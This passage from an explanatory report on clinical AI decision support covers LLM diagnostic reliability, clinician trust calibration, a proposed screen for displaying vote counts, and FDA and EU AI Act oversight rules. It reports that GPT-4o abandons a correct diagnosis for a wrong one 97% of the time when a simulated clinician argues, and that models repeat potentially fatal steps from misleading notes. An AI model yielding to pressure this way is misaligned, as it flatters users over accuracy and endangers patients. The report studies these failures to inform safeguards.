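The misleading notes also proposed harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of the 20 runs. Lopez and colleagues then applied a form of self-consistency, keeping only steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This left 5.3% of the potentially fatal steps and 73.1% of the helpful steps from the expert notes. Comparing 32.1% with 5.3% exaggerates the benefit, because a user who asks once would see only one of the 20 runs. For GPT-4o, 29.6% of the potentially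 fatal steps remained after this filtering, because the same misleading notes had influenced most of its runs.

A simpler remedy was to add a statement of doubt to the clinician's notes, such as "I am not confident in my reasoning". Misleading notes had lowered the rate at which GPT-5 included the right diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding the statement removed this loss and preserved the benefit of expert notes, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

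Challenging the model's answer is also an unreliable way to check it. When the simulated clinician argued for a different diagnosis, GPT-4o switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one every time, but it also switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one 97% of the time. Versions of GPT-5 with more reasoning changed a right diagnosis only 6–7% of the time, but they accepted only 26–28% of correct challenges.

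Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians who use easily swayed models get the model's list before entering their own reasoning. This keeps the clinician's mistakes from influencing the model's list, but the model's mistakes can still influence the clinician. A hospital could avoid both problems by having the clinician record an answer before seeing the model's, giving the model only the case, and then comparing the two answers. The CORA dermatology study showed, however, that keeping the first answers independent doesn't ensure that clinicians handle disagreement well.

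### Asking clinicians to judge the advice

Clinicians might rely on advice more appropriately if they had to judge it first. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 patient histories, each with a list of ten diagnoses from an AI system, and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses. Half of the lists included the correct diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought each list included it.

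The physicians who answered this question diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They correctly judged 87 of 100 lists that contained the right diagnosis, but only 36 of 100 that did not. Overall, they thought about three quarters of the lists contained the right diagnosis, when only half did.

Physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they had correctly judged whether the AI's list contained the right diagnosis, and 20.8% when they had misjudged it. A physician who already knows the diagnosis can easily see whether it is on the list, so this difference doesn't show that judging the AI better would improve diagnosis.

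The experiment was small, and it asked physicians a question rather than training them. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that nothing on the screen helped physicians judge the list or warned them that they were too trusting. The trial in Pakistan can't show whether a full training course would help, because everyone in it had taken one.

Practice with feedback might work better. Gurney and colleagues describe participants who made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI better. The researchers take this as a sign that people learn through exposure when to trust a system. But exposure alone may not be enough, since physicians in experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw the outcomes of 60 patients and still believed false AI labels. Training would probably have to show clinicians directly which advice was wrong.

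### A screen for a 14 to 6 vote

Suppose that a model answers 20 times about the 55-year-old man with chest pain from the earlier example. Fourteen samples name Dressler syndrome and six name a new heart attack. A screen could combine these elements (the record of similar cases is invented):

| What the doctor sees | What the doctor can check | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Their own first diagnosis, which the model has not seen | Whether the advice has changed their mind | The CORA study had physicians answer first, but did not compare this with other orders |
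| "Dressler syndrome: 14 of 20. New heart attack: 6 of 20." | Whether the model wavers, and between which diagnoses | Apparently none with clinicians |
| "Right in 36 of 60 similar cases with a vote this close" | How much weight to give such a vote | The 272-person study supports a record of similar cases, but did not combine it with votes |
| Evidence for and against each diagnosis, quoted from the record | Whether the findings are real and fit the diagnosis | Everett and colleagues tested critiques as part of a larger system |
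| "Repeat the troponin test" | Which diagnosis the new result supports | No separate test |
| A list of what the model read, without the triage nurse's opinion | Whether someone else's guess could have influenced the answer | Simulations by Lopez and colleagues show the risk, but did not test a display |

The vote is evidence of which diagnosis the model favours, and does not mean that the man has a 70% chance of Dressler syndrome. By the formula that Aggarwal and colleagues use to decide when to stop sampling, a vote of 14 to 6 makes it 96% likely that the model really favours Dressler syndrome over a heart attack. The count also varies by chance, so if the model names Dressler syndrome 70% of the time, a new set of 20 samples would usually contain between 10 and 17 votes for it. The record of similar cases is more useful. It suggests that such an answer is right about 60% of the time, although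 with 60 cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 71%.

Showing the evidence behind the majority and minority answers could help most. The majority answers might rule out a heart attack because the man's troponin is normal, while the minority answers might include the fact that his pain began only that morning and that troponin can take hours to rise. The doctor can then look up when the nurse took the blood and order another test, which would provide new evidence about the man.

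A possible heart attack also deserves more attention than six votes would normally get, because missing one could kill the man. A fixed rule that hides answers with less than a third of the votes would remove it. The screen should probably show a dangerous diagnosis even if it gets only one vote, although this would cause some false alarms. Nobody appears to have tested the whole screen, and a busy doctor might read only the top line.

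### Legal requirements for review and oversight

In the United States, an explanation can affect whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. It must also be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

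The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its final but non-binding guidance. To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers:

- state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs;
- describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and on what data;
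- show the facts about the patient that bear on the recommendation, including any missing data.

One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device because clinicians can't see which information it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which factors influenced the recommendation.

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, however good its explanation, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. FDA's examples of devices include software that uses reported ECG changes and blood results to identify possible heart attacks, so the screen for the man with chest pain would probably be a device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the boundary is uncertain for less urgent cases because the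 agency has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

In the European Union, Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires developers to make effective human oversight possible, so that the people responsible can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, notes that medical devices fall under the later date. The separate duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital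 Omnibus on AI*.

Clinicians may want practical guidance more than the technical information that regulators ask for. Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, analysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to use and act on the output, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty and errors.

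The US condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible and does not require developers to prove that clinicians catch the software's errors. FDA mentions only that some developers may need usability tests. In the CORA study, physicians had to review the cited passages and still accepted many wrong answers, so the opportunity to review advice is not a reliable safeguard by itself. Before relying on clinicians' review, a hospital could give them a set of cases that includes known wrong advice and measure how much of that advice they reject.
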